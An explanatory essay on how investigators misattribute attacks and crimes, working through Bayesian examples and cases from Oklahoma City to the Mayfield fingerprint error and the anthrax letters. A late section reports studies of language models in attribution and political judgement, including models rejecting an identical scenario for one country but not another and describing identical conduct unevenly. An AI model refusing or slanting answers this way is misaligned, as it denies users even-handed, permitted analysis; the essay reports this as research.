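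Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several reasons why people give "all other" too little probability. They mainly blame availability, because people judge a category by the examples that come to mind, and a missing branch no longer prompts any. Ambiguity can add to the problem, because someone who does think of an unlisted cause may file it under a branch that is still there. The formula also implies that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower in experiments. The formula is therefore only approximately right, but this doesn't undermine the finding about vague descriptions.

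### Oklahoma City and Oslo

In real investigations, the true explanation is usually on some people's lists but not on others'. The people discussing the case on television may be among those who haven't considered it.

A truck bomb exploded outside the federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995 and killed 168 people. Islamist extremists had set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York two years earlier, so it was reasonable to suspect a similar group, but commentators went much further. On CBS that day, the terrorism analyst Steven Emerson said that the bombers had wanted as many casualties as possible and called this "a Middle Eastern trait". Police circulated a bulletin for men of Middle Eastern appearance in a brown pickup, and federal agents questioned and later released a Jordanian-American traveller.

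The FBI never announced that foreigners were responsible. Its agents found an identification number on a piece of the truck's axle and traced the vehicle to a rental shop in Kansas. On 20 April the bureau released sketches of two white men. On 21 April it located Timothy McVeigh, an American army veteran, in an Oklahoma jail. A state trooper had stopped him for a missing number plate less than 90 minutes after the explosion.

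The date of the attack was an important clue from the start. It was the second anniversary of the fire that ended the FBI's siege of a religious sect near Waco, Texas, an event that had enraged anti-government extremists. A foreign group with no reason to choose that day had about a 1 in 365 chance of hitting it. Suppose an American extremist had a 1 in 5 chance of choosing it. The date would then be 73 times as likely if the attacker was an American extremist, and someone who began 90% sure that a foreign group was responsible should become only 11% sure. A ratio of 73 is too high, because almost every date is the anniversary of something, but a ratio of 10 would still bring that person to roughly even odds. The date gave no evidence to a commentator who was comparing only foreign groups, because it did not favour one of them over another.

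A car bomb exploded in Oslo's government quarter at 15:25 on 22 July 2011 and killed eight people. The mistaken belief that jihadists were responsible lasted for hours. Jihadists were plausible suspects because Norway had soldiers in Afghanistan and police had arrested men over a suspected al-Qaeda plot the year before. *The New York Times* reported that a jihadist group had claimed responsibility, based on an online post that its author later withdrew. The British newspaper *The Sun* called the attacks an "Al-Qaeda" massacre and Norway's 9/11 on a front page.

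Norway's government named no culprit that afternoon. About two hours after the bomb, a man in police uniform began shooting people at the governing Labour Party's youth camp on the island of Utøya, where he killed 69. Survivors described a fair-haired man who spoke Norwegian. Police arrested Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian right-wing extremist, on the island at about 18:30 and said that evening that the suspect was Norwegian. The target was a strong clue, because an enemy of the Labour Party had a much clearer reason to attack its youth wing than al-Qaeda did.

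Official expectations also had a gap, though a narrower one than the newspapers'. Early in 2011, Norway's security service predicted that far-right and far-left groups would pose no serious threat to the country that year. Breivik did not belong to any such group when he attacked. The forecast may have been right about those groups while leaving out a man working alone.

### Solar Sunrise and the Illinois water pump

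In February 1998 someone broke into unclassified US military computers, an episode investigators named Solar Sunrise. The United States was then moving forces to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and several of the computers handled military logistics. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, warned President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a real cyberwar, possibly from Iraq.

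The government did not publicly conclude that Iraq was responsible, and the FBI kept tracing the connections. On 25 February, its agents searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. In March, Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who had been coaching the two teenagers.

Officials had reason to keep teenagers on the list. Four years earlier, a 16-year-old in London had helped break into the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory, and that case had also raised fears of a foreign state. The Solar Sunrise intruders used a well-known flaw that already had a fix, and either Iraq or a schoolboy could have exploited it. The route through the Emirates was also weak evidence, since intruders anywhere could route an attack through a computer there. That left the timing, which mattered only if teenagers were less likely to attack during a crisis than at other times.

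In these three cases officials considered a wrong explanation but did not publish it as a finding, as an official body in Illinois later did. A pump at a small water utility near Springfield burned out in November 2011. A repairman checked the computer logs and found that someone had connected from a Russian internet address five months earlier, using a contractor's login. On 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which shares information among police and other agencies, reported that an intruder in Russia had stolen the login and destroyed the pump by switching the system on and off. Joe Weiss, a specialist in industrial control systems, publicized the report's contents a week later, and the national press covered the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

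After investigating, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security announced on 22 November that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. The pump had failed because of an ordinary malfunction. The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, had connected to the system himself in June, while on a family holiday in Russia, because the utility had asked for his help. He told *Wired* that one phone call would have cleared the matter up.

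The intrusion theory seemed stronger than it was because no other single story explained both the Russian connection and the broken pump. The truth was a coincidence of two ordinary events, which has no obvious place on a list of suspects. The centre could have asked separately how often pumps burn out and how often a contractor logs in while travelling. The answers would have made the coincidence look quite likely, especially since the two events were five months apart.

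### Stuxnet, an attack that looked like breakage

A list that contains only faults is just as dangerous. The Stuxnet sabotage program made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant run at damaging speeds, and an earlier version interfered with their gas valves. The centrifuges were fragile, and according to the journalist Kim Zetter, Iran could expect to replace around 800 a year of the about 8,700 it had installed. Around the start of 2010, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors noticed workers removing them much faster, by most estimates at least 1,000 within a few months.

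Iran's engineers apparently blamed poor parts and workmanship. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the attackers, whom he identified as the United States and Israel, had intended this, and that Iran had dismissed some of its staff. His account relies largely on unnamed officials on the attackers' side, so it is better evidence of what the attackers hoped for than of what engineers in Natanz believed. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation.

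The engineers knew about sabotage. In 2007 the head of Iran's nuclear agency had said that someone had tampered with imported power supplies. But no publicly known computer program had destroyed industrial machinery, so sabotage by software was probably not on their list of explanations, and the recorded readings that the program showed operators looked normal. A sudden rise in breakages should have raised the probability of every explanation that predicted one. With sabotage by software left out, most of that increase went to a bad batch of parts.

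The true explanation came from outside the plant. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the program while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. By November, Symantec researchers had worked out that it altered the speed of motors like those in centrifuges. Later that month, President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems in some of Iran's centrifuges.

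### Closed lists in automated attribution

Some newer attribution tools build the closed list into the software. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system in which language models search a library of 2,199 reports on past attacks and then name the group behind a new attack. The system's formal definition requires the answer to come from the set of known groups, which has no entry for a new group.

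Rani and Shukla tested the system on 30 reports that were too recent to have been in the models' training data. They counted an answer as correct if any of three attempts was right. GPT-4o, the best model at naming groups, chose the right group first in 63% of cases and the right country in 87%. It got 11 groups wrong but only 4 countries, so about seven of the errors named another group from the same country. In both errors that they describe in detail, the system confused groups from the same country. It mistook APT28 for APT29, both Russian, and the Lazarus Group for Kimsuky, both North Korean.

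Rani and Shukla see this as a strength, since the right group came second in both examples. That is fair if the culprit is on the list. If it isn't, a tool that tends to pick the closest match will attribute a new group's attack to a known one and give reasons for doing so. In the first example, the system justified its choice by noting that APT29 attacks governments and armed forces and uses phishing. APT28 does all of that too, so the likelihood ratio between them on this evidence is close to 1. GPT-4o, which also runs most of the system, rated the system's explanations 8.9 out of 10 for fluency, but none of its scores measured whether the attribution was correct. The models in this test are now several generations old, but a better model would still have to choose from the same list.

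Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, studied failures across a wider range of security work, including attribution, forecasting and choosing defences. When the evidence was uncertain, models fell back on memorised links between groups and their usual methods. In one example, an analysis attributed the 2023 attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit to a group called Silence because of a tool associated with it, although later evidence pointed to another group, Cl0p. The rate of failures involving unseen patterns was 22% for general-purpose models and 28% for specialised security agents.

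Neither study shows directly what happens when the culprit is new, because Cl0p and the groups in the AURA examples were all already known. Researchers could easily test this directly by removing every report about one group from the library, taking its name off the list, and seeing whom the tool names as the culprit in that group's attacks.

Meng and colleagues tested something close to a catch-all. For unfamiliar threats, they told models to offer cautious hypotheses, mark what was unknown and list the evidence that would settle the question. The failure rate for unseen patterns in general-purpose models fell from 22% to 11% with these instructions and similar ones for other kinds of failure. Fresher and better-filtered reports without the instructions reduced it only to 20%.

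## How a favoured suspect changes the reading of evidence

Investigators can start with a fair record and a complete list of suspects and still blame the wrong one. Most evidence needs interpreting, and an investigator who already suspects actor A may see A's habits in an unclear log entry or explain away a clue that does not fit. The suspicion then counts twice, first as the prior and again in how the investigator reads the evidence.

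### Counting the prior twice

In the worked example, a feature in the attackers' code lowered the probability of A from 70% to 58%. To get that result, investigators had to judge how probable the feature was under each explanation without considering how likely each explanation was. This is hard to do because if A seems guilty, an odd piece of code will tend to look like A's work. In the simplest version of the error, the investigators multiply by the prior a second time.

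| Explanation | Prior | Prior again | Probability of the feature | Product | Mistaken posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.147 | 84% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.024 | 14% |
| All others | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2% |

B is twice as likely as A to leave this feature, yet the investigators' confidence in A rises from 70% to 84%. They began by judging A 3.5 times as likely as B to be responsible. The feature should have lowered that ratio to 1.75, but it rises to about six. In effect, the investigators have treated a clue that favours B by 2 to 1 as if it favoured A by 1.75 to 1.

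With two suspects, A and B, prior odds O in favour of A, and a clue with likelihood ratio L for A over B, the correct posterior odds are O × L. An investigator who counts the prior twice gets O² × L, which is higher than the starting odds whenever O × L is greater than 1, that is, whenever A would still be the more likely suspect after a correct calculation. The investigator will therefore see every clue as further evidence of A's guilt, unless the clue is strong enough to make B the more likely suspect.

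More evidence may not help. After a second, independent clue of the same kind, the correct probabilities are 50% for B and 44% for A. Investigators who count their initial 70% for A again with each clue will be 91% sure that A did it.

Real investigators don't multiply by the prior on purpose, and they may inflate A's fit by less than this. But even if they only treated the code feature as neutral, their estimate for A would stay at 70%, which is 12 points too high.

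### How much a hostile reputation adds

Few experiments have measured this kind of effect in attribution. In *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, Gomez (2019) asked people to judge invented cases in which a state was suspected of a damaging cyber operation. Participants received two figures, the share of such operations worldwide that states are behind and the accuracy of attributions, and then estimated the probability that the suspected state was responsible. Gomez varied the suspect's reputation and the order of the two figures, and analysed answers from 176 students and 200 government employees.

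The correct answer under Bayes' rule was 14.3%. The calculation works as it does in the taxicab problem. For example, a base rate of 4% and a method that is right 80% of the time would give that figure. The participants' mean answers were near 22%, so they overestimated, but much less than people usually do in the taxicab problem. However, the mean doesn't show how individuals answered. It would also be about 22% if one person in nine answered 80% and everyone else answered 14.3%.

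A hostile image of the suspect state raised the government employees' estimates by 9.32 percentage points but had no reliable effect on the students'. The students' estimates were 7.58 points higher when they saw the accuracy of attribution before the base rate, but this order had no reliable effect among the employees.

So each effect appeared in one group but not the other. That difference could be chance, so it doesn't establish that officials have firmer views of foreign states or that students are more easily led by whatever they read first. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, and half of the 200 employees saw each version, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 7 points. A true effect of 5 points in both groups could easily show up in only one. Gomez concludes that a belligerent history leads people to overestimate a state's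 guilt despite contrary information, and he worries that this could help disputes to escalate. He may be right, but the experiments support this only modestly.

The employees may not have made a mistake at all. The 14.3% benchmark uses a worldwide base rate, which covers peaceful and belligerent states alike. A state with a record of attacking others is presumably more likely than average to have carried out this attack, so a sensible estimate would be above 14.3%. Adding 9.32 points to the benchmark gives about 24%. Bayes' rule would produce that figure if a guilty state were 1.9 times as likely as an innocent one to have a hostile reputation, which doesn't seem excessive.

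If the base rate had come from the suspect's own record, the prior would already include the hostility, and adding 9 points for it would be double counting. Investigators can use a country's past behaviour to set the prior or to adjust it, but not both.

### When several investigators share an assumption

Gomez recommends that organisations share more information, so that differing beliefs can offset any one bias. This works only if their beliefs differ. When several organisations start with the same assumption, their agreement can look like independent confirmation of it.

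Suppose a security company working from its own evidence names A 80% of the time when A is guilty and 20% of the time when B is guilty. A government that considers A and B equally likely to be guilty hears three companies name A. The first company worked independently. The strength of their agreement as evidence against A depends on how often each of the other two adopts the first company's answer.

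| How often the other two adopt the first company's answer | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 64 | 98% |
| Half of the time | 9 | 90% |
| Always | 4 | 80% |

Even occasional copying removes much of the value of the second and third opinions, and outsiders usually can't tell how often it happens.

Companies can also share an assumption without copying each other. In the worked example, any company that starts out 70% sure of A because of the public record will name A whether or not the code feature is present, with 77% confidence if it is missing. Three such companies will agree whatever the code looks like, so a reader who already knows A's record learns nothing from their agreement. If all three also double count, each will report that it is 84% sure. A reader who starts from even odds and treats these reports as three separate findings would be more than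 99% sure, although the evidence and the record together support 58%.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British and American intelligence officials both judged that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Both relied heavily on a single defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims German intelligence had passed on. He later admitted making them up.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

An American fingerprint case shows both errors in unusual detail, because investigators later identified the real source of the print. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van, and Interpol passed images of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features in one of the prints and ran a computer search of a database covering more than 47 million people. The candidates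 included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

Green decided that the print was Mayfield's. John Massey, a retired examiner on contract to the laboratory, verified the match, and the unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed. The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, after two weeks, and the FBI apologised.

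In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General named the real resemblance between the two men's prints as the first cause of the mistaken identification. As many as 10 features matched in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The office knew of no demonstrated case in which prints from different people had shared more than eight or nine such features.

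The computer search made such a coincidence much more likely. If a finger had a 1 in 100 million chance of resembling the Madrid print this closely by accident, checking the ten fingers of one suspect would produce a false match once in 10 million cases. Checking the 470 million fingers in the database would produce about five false matches. One member of an international panel that reviewed the error had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in earlier work, and all but one had begun with a computer search.

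The resemblance explains why Green took Mayfield seriously, but it doesn't explain the rest of his evidence. In *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of its review, the office compared the features Green marked before and after he saw Mayfield's print. He had changed the type or position of five of his seven original features, each time bringing them closer to Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that four of those five original readings had been correct.

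Green also charted five features that the Madrid print alone gave little or no reason to see. Daoud's finger has no features at those points. These five features raised the number of matching features from 10 to 15, above the laboratory's threshold of 12. A match with fewer than 12 needed a supervisor's written approval. The office doubted that requiring this approval would have prevented the error, since the supervisor would probably have been Wieners.

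The office calls this circular reasoning. The examiner assumes that the suspect left the print, uses the suspect's finger to interpret the blurred parts, and then counts the result as evidence for that assumption. This is a form of double counting. An examiner who reads blurred areas this way will find extra matches whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so those matches have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

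The examiners treated even smaller details, such as pores and ridge edges, in much the same way. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", although they were missing from another impression of the same finger taken on the same day. The examiners accepted details in unclear areas when they matched Mayfield's, but apparently dismissed mismatches there as distortion. None of the tiny details they relied on matched Daoud's finger.

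#### Four experts, but how many opinions?

In its affidavit, the FBI told the court that Massey and Wieners had both verified a "100% identification". But Wieners had only reviewed his colleagues' work, and he later admitted that his high regard for them had biased him. Massey examined the print, but he already knew Green's conclusion. Members of the international panel thought this had "tainted" both checks.

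The Inspector General, however, did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey declined to be interviewed, but other witnesses described him as careful and independent-minded. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed outside expert with no reason to defer to the FBI, also matched the print to Mayfield.

That seems a little generous to the procedure. Moses was free from pressure within the laboratory, but he evidently knew what the bureau had concluded, because he later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His opinion shows that the resemblance could mislead an outsider who knew the FBI's answer, but not what he would have said without knowing it. The office found that verifiers hardly ever disagreed with examiners. In about three years as unit chief, Wieners had never had to settle a dispute between the two,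 even though his unit had completed thousands of identifications. The examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may seldom have looked for mistakes.

On 13 April the Spanish police laboratory reported that its comparison with Mayfield's fingerprints was negative. The FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident" in their match before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid to present the FBI's case, and the Spanish agreed to look again. The affidavit described that meeting so ambiguously that the judge believed the Spanish police had accepted the match.

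#### The role of Mayfield's religion

Mayfield is a Muslim, and he said the FBI had targeted him for his faith, which the bureau denied. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006), the review supported each side in part. His religion cannot explain the original match, because the laboratory didn't know what it was. The examiners' records in March showed his name, an arrest record and the fact that he had given fingerprints at a military installation.

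By the time the Spanish objected, the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim, that he had represented a convicted terrorist and that he had contacts whom the FBI was investigating. Wieners conceded that they might have rechecked the match more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that the laboratory failed to catch its error mainly because the prints were similar and it had faith in its own examiners, but that Mayfield's religion and the other facts about him probably contributed.

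Agents outside the laboratory gave religion some weight too. The Spanish police believed that radical Muslims had carried out the bombings, and a federal prosecutor called Mayfield's faith a "mildly corroborating factor". An FBI analyst said it would have been "puzzling" if the print had belonged to a non-Muslim. But the Inspector General found that the fingerprint drove the investigation and that agents would have used the same methods on anyone matched to the print.

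His religion did carry some information, though counting it makes many people uneasy. The real source was likely to be a Muslim, while an accidental match could have been to anybody in the database. The affidavit also mentioned his visits to a mosque, his client and his telephone contacts. All of these are much more likely for a Muslim lawyer than for other lawyers, so they were not separate pieces of evidence.

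What the agents found out about Mayfield had no bearing on whether the two fingerprints matched. The agents suspected him because the laboratory was certain of the match, and the laboratory was slower to doubt itself partly because of what they had found. Each had some reason to treat the other's conclusions as confirmation, though neither had independent evidence that he was involved.

### Experts who contradicted themselves

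Mayfield's case is a single error, and the prints were exceptionally similar. Dror, Charlton and Péron tested whether expectations sway examiners in ordinary cases (*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, 2006). They recruited five experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next year. A colleague then handed each expert a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone.

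Each expert was actually looking at a pair from their own past work, which they had declared a definite match about five years earlier. Two other specialists who knew nothing of the experiment confirmed that all five pairs matched. Only one expert stood by the earlier decision. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample. Dror and colleagues reply that even if they had tested 50 people and none of the other 45 had changed their minds, nearly 10% would still have been susceptible. But some experts would have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more out of five would change by chance only about once in 2,000 experiments. Even if these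 prints were hard enough to raise the rate to 30%, that would happen only about 3% of the time.

So the false story very probably did affect them. The result doesn't show how many examiners in general would give in to it, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The suggestion was also extreme, because anyone who believed that this was the notorious Madrid pair had excellent grounds for thinking the prints did not match. The experts' mistake was to report that belief as something they had seen in the ridges.

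A second study used more ordinary suggestions. Six examiners each re-examined eight sets of prints they had previously judged, and two-thirds of them contradicted themselves at least once, PsyBlog's *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions* reports. This is much weaker evidence than the first study, even though it looks like a replication. If each examiner had a 10% chance of changing each decision without any suggestion, they would have a 57% chance of changing at least one of the eight, and four or more of the six would contradict themselves about half the time.

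Suggestion appears to matter most when the evidence is unclear. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, students were more likely to call two prints a match after seeing emotional material such as gruesome crime-scene photographs, but only if the prints were ambiguous. Experts also disagree for other reasons. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions* attributes much of the variation to examiners requiring different amounts of agreement between prints before declaring a match, and much of the rest to individual examiners being inconsistent. Examiners usually reached unanimous conclusions on the best and worst images.

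Fingerprint examiners can avoid reasoning backwards from the suspect by recording the features of the crime-scene print before they see any print to compare it with. A procedure called sequential unmasking requires them to work in this order.

### When it is rational to read evidence through a prior

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis defended interpreting evidence in light of existing beliefs, a practice that looks a lot like these errors. He argued that nobody can interpret facts without some theory of what is going on, and that scientists also trust a well-supported theory over an odd result. A physicist whose student reports a particle travelling faster than light will suspect the equipment, and will almost certainly be right. Governments receive so many confused and contradictory reports that an official who changed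 course with each one could not have a policy. Jervis also pointed out that people who turn out to be right are often no more open-minded than those who turn out to be wrong.

Bayes' rule justifies some doubt about evidence that clears a favoured suspect. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that A is guilty, and a source that is right 80% of the time says that A is innocent. The investigators' confidence in A's guilt should fall to 83%, so the source is probably mistaken. They can conclude this without bias, even though they would have believed the same source if it had accused A.

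But investigators can't then go back to 95%. If a second source of the same quality independently clears A, the probability that A is responsible falls to 54%, and after a third it falls to 23%. Investigators who dismiss each report as "probably wrong" and then forget about it will still be at 95% after all three. This version of the error is hard to notice because each dismissal looks reasonable at the time.

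Jervis's defence also doesn't cover using the interpretation as new evidence. Investigators who are 70% sure of A may reasonably guess that an unreadable log entry records A's login. But the guess came from the prior, so it gives them no reason to be surer of A. Green could have said that the blurred areas of the print were consistent with Mayfield's finger, but he was wrong to add them to the count.

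Jervis knew that people don't realise how much their expectations have shaped what they see, and that they take evidence as confirming their view when it fits other views equally well. He thought that decision-makers more often err by clinging to an established belief than by giving it up too easily. An investigator can therefore use his argument to defend saying "I read this report as hostile because of A's record", but not to defend saying that the report proves A is hostile.

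### The same act by different countries

Language models learn from text in which some countries appear as aggressors far more often than others, so they could plausibly share this bias. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models pairs of invented scenarios that were identical except that the attacking country and its target were swapped. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target. The 5,600 pairs were built from 61 scenarios and 32 pairs of countries.

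Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each pair of answers and gave up to three points for unequal treatment in each of five areas: wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and assignment of responsibility. The maximum score was 15. Half of the country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, which were either fictional or had no notable recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

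All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. On average, wording contributed most to this gap, followed by the assignment of responsibility. The models were most uneven on China and Taiwan, followed closely by Russia and Ukraine. Both Qwen models, which are Chinese, were especially uneven when China was one of the two countries.

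These gaps are real but fairly small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency. One model scored 3.75 even on the control pairs, and rewording a prompt's opening sentence changed the answers a good deal. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the effect of rewording when the countries were in conflict or tension, and 0.57 when they were not. Bias in the judging model doesn't seem to explain the result, because its scores hardly changed when the researchers hid the countries' names. A second judging model scored more harshly but ranked the seven models almost identically.

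Some of the unevenness came from models rejecting the scenario. Qwen3.5-122B rejected it for one country but not the other in 22% of the pairs in conflict or tension, and leaving out pairs with rejected scenarios lowered its score on such countries from 4.96 to 3.27. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that the disparities may partly reflect learned priors about which events are plausible. Such priors would be useful for judging whether an attack had happened, but the prompt stated what had happened and who had done it, and a country's reputation has no bearing on which law the act broke. When explicitly told to accept the scenario, both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7 became more even-handed.

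The experiment is only indirect evidence about attribution, because no model had to work out who was responsible. The main score measures how much two answers differ, so a high score need not mean that a model was harsher on the usual suspect. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it low, which may have affected the results. Still, changing the country's name changed how these models described identical conduct. An analyst who asks a model to assess the evidence against Russia would do well to ask again with another country's name.

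## How the search follows the suspect, and why correction is slow

The FBI's examiners misread a fingerprint they already had. Investigators also choose which evidence to collect, usually with a suspect in mind. Suppose someone leaks a company's designs, and the suspects are a foreign hacking group and an employee with a grudge. A team that suspects the hackers will ask for records of overseas network traffic and question the staff who opened strange emails. It probably won't ask for the door records that would show the employee in the server room at midnight, and if the company erases those after 30 days, nobody can check them later. The team stops looking once it has enough evidence against the hackers to satisfy its managers.

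The resulting file contains a lot about A and almost nothing about B. A later reader can easily conclude that the team examined B and found nothing.

### What an empty search is worth

Finding no trace of B counts in B's favour only if somebody would probably have found one had B been guilty. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is:

P(no trace | B did it) / P(no trace | B did not do it)

Suppose that B would leave no such traces if innocent, so the bottom figure is 1. If a search would find a guilty B's traces 80% of the time, the top figure is 0.2, and finding none multiplies the odds that B is guilty by 0.2. If nobody searched, a guilty B's traces may still have had a 5% chance of turning up by accident, perhaps because a cleaner mentioned seeing B. The lack of traces then multiplies the odds by only 0.95.

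With the priors from the worked example, the results are:

| Explanation | Prior | Searched for B's traces, found none | Nobody looked, none turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 83% | 71% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| All others | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Someone who wrongly assumes that investigators searched for evidence against B will be 83% sure of A instead of 71%. The sentence "we found no evidence against B" is true whether or not anyone looked, so it means little unless the report also describes how thorough the search was.

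A thorough search of A causes the opposite problem, because almost anyone looks odd under enough scrutiny. Suppose investigators check 20 separate things about A, each of which would look suspicious for one in ten innocent people. An innocent A has an 88% chance of looking suspicious on at least one check, and will look suspicious on two on average. Two suspicious facts about A are therefore poor evidence until investigators run the same checks on B.

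### Starting with the likeliest suspect

It still makes sense to begin with A. If there is time for only one search, and a search of the right suspect succeeds 80% of the time, then searching A gives a 56% chance of solving the case and searching B gives 16%. That difference matters a lot if the culprit may strike again next week.

If the search of A finds nothing, A falls to 32% and B rises to 45%. A search of B now has a 36% chance of success, against 25% for a second search of A. The 25% is too high, because a second search tends to miss whatever the first one missed. Investigators who started with A because it offered the best chance of success should therefore search B next.

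The order of the search should also depend on how much work each check takes. If investigating A takes a month and checking the door records takes an hour, the team should check the door records first, even though B is less likely. The Illinois centre that blamed a Russian hacker for a burnt-out pump could have begun by phoning the contractor. Copying records takes less work than analysing them, so a team working on A can still preserve evidence about B that is about to disappear.

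Time pressure also makes people slower to give up their first suspect. In a 2007 experiment, the psychologists Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag found that police officers under time pressure held more firmly to their initial belief and responded less to later evidence.

### Naming a suspect halfway through the file

In *Prime Suspect* (2009), the legal scholar Barbara O'Brien tested whether committing to a suspect early changes what people look for. Participants read a realistic police file on a shooting, which she describes in detail in *A Recipe for Bias* (2009). The file's first half points to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had fired some months earlier. He has a minor criminal record and no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly identifies him as a man who bought cigarettes three blocks away, 15 minutes before the shooting.

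The second half adds some evidence against Briggs, including an unregistered gun of the right calibre, but also weakens the case. The shooting probably happened an hour later than police had thought, so the cigarettes matter less and other people's alibis may no longer cover the time of the shooting. The victim's nephew gambles and stands to inherit half of a fortune. A man who looks nothing like Briggs has tried to pawn items like those missing from the house.

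O'Brien asked some participants, but not others, to name a suspect halfway through the case file. Practically everyone she asked named the obvious suspect, according to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about an early version of the work. By the end, those who had named a suspect were more inclined to confirm his guilt than those who hadn't. O'Brien assessed this by what they remembered, how they interpreted unclear evidence and which leads they wanted police to follow. Both groups had read the same file, so the evidence can't explain the difference.

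In a second experiment, some participants named a suspect and then had to explain how he might be innocent. They showed no more bias than people who had never named anyone. Asking participants to name two more suspects did not reduce bias, perhaps because people can add names to a list without reconsidering the evidence against the first one.

*A Recipe for Bias* reports two experiments with the same file. In both, O'Brien told some participants that others would judge how persuasively they argued their case. In the first, everyone chose the three most promising of 25 leads, eight of which concerned Briggs. Participants preparing to persuade chose an average of 1.54 leads about him, against 1.05 in the comparison group. Later evidence that was unclear or awkward for the case reduced their certainty about Briggs by an average of only 0.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.76 in the comparison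 group. The second experiment, with 96 people, found the same pattern on fewer measures.

These effects are moderate, and the participants were not detectives. Someone picking at random would have chosen an average of 0.96 leads about Briggs, so the comparison group barely favoured him, even though everyone in that experiment had named a suspect halfway through. Having to argue for a conclusion seems to have mattered more in that experiment than having stated one. O'Brien points out that prosecutors must do both, and that their commitment is far more public.

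The seriousness of the crime may matter too. In *Let's find the evidence*, Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers (2010) also had people read a case and choose the next inquiries. People favored incriminating inquiries more strongly when the crime was more serious, though O'Brien found no such effect when she varied seriousness.

### The anthrax letters

Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland had shared with laboratories around the world. Investigators came to suspect an insider, and Steven Hatfill had worked at the institute.

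In August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Hatfill a "person of interest", as ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million* (2008) recounts. Agents watched him around the clock. Louisiana State University fired him after hearing from the Justice Department, according to Truthout's *DOJ, FBI Close Investigation Into 2001 Anthrax Attacks*.

Investigators found things that looked suspicious. In 2001 Hatfill had filled several prescriptions for Cipro, the only drug with US approval for treating inhaled anthrax. But he had a persistent infection that would explain them, as the Justice Department acknowledged in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *DOJ Anthrax Report Working Thread*. Investigators can expect to find oddities like this when they examine one person's life closely enough.

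In 2008 the Los Angeles Times reported that FBI agents had chafed at their supervisors' "obsession" with Hatfill. The lack of results should have counted in his favour. If each year of scrutiny had an independent 50% chance of exposing a guilty man, three fruitless years should have divided the odds of his guilt by eight.

The case took so long partly because of the focus on Hatfill and partly because scientists had to develop tests for several mutations found in the letters' spores. The FBI then compared those spores with samples from many laboratories and concluded that the letters' spores descended from a flask labelled RMR-1029 at the army institute. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept it. Investigators could not have used this to clear him in 2002, because nobody yet knew that the flask mattered.

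Bruce Ivins, another scientist at the institute, was in charge of the flask. He died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The U.S. Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010, concluding in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that he had acted alone.

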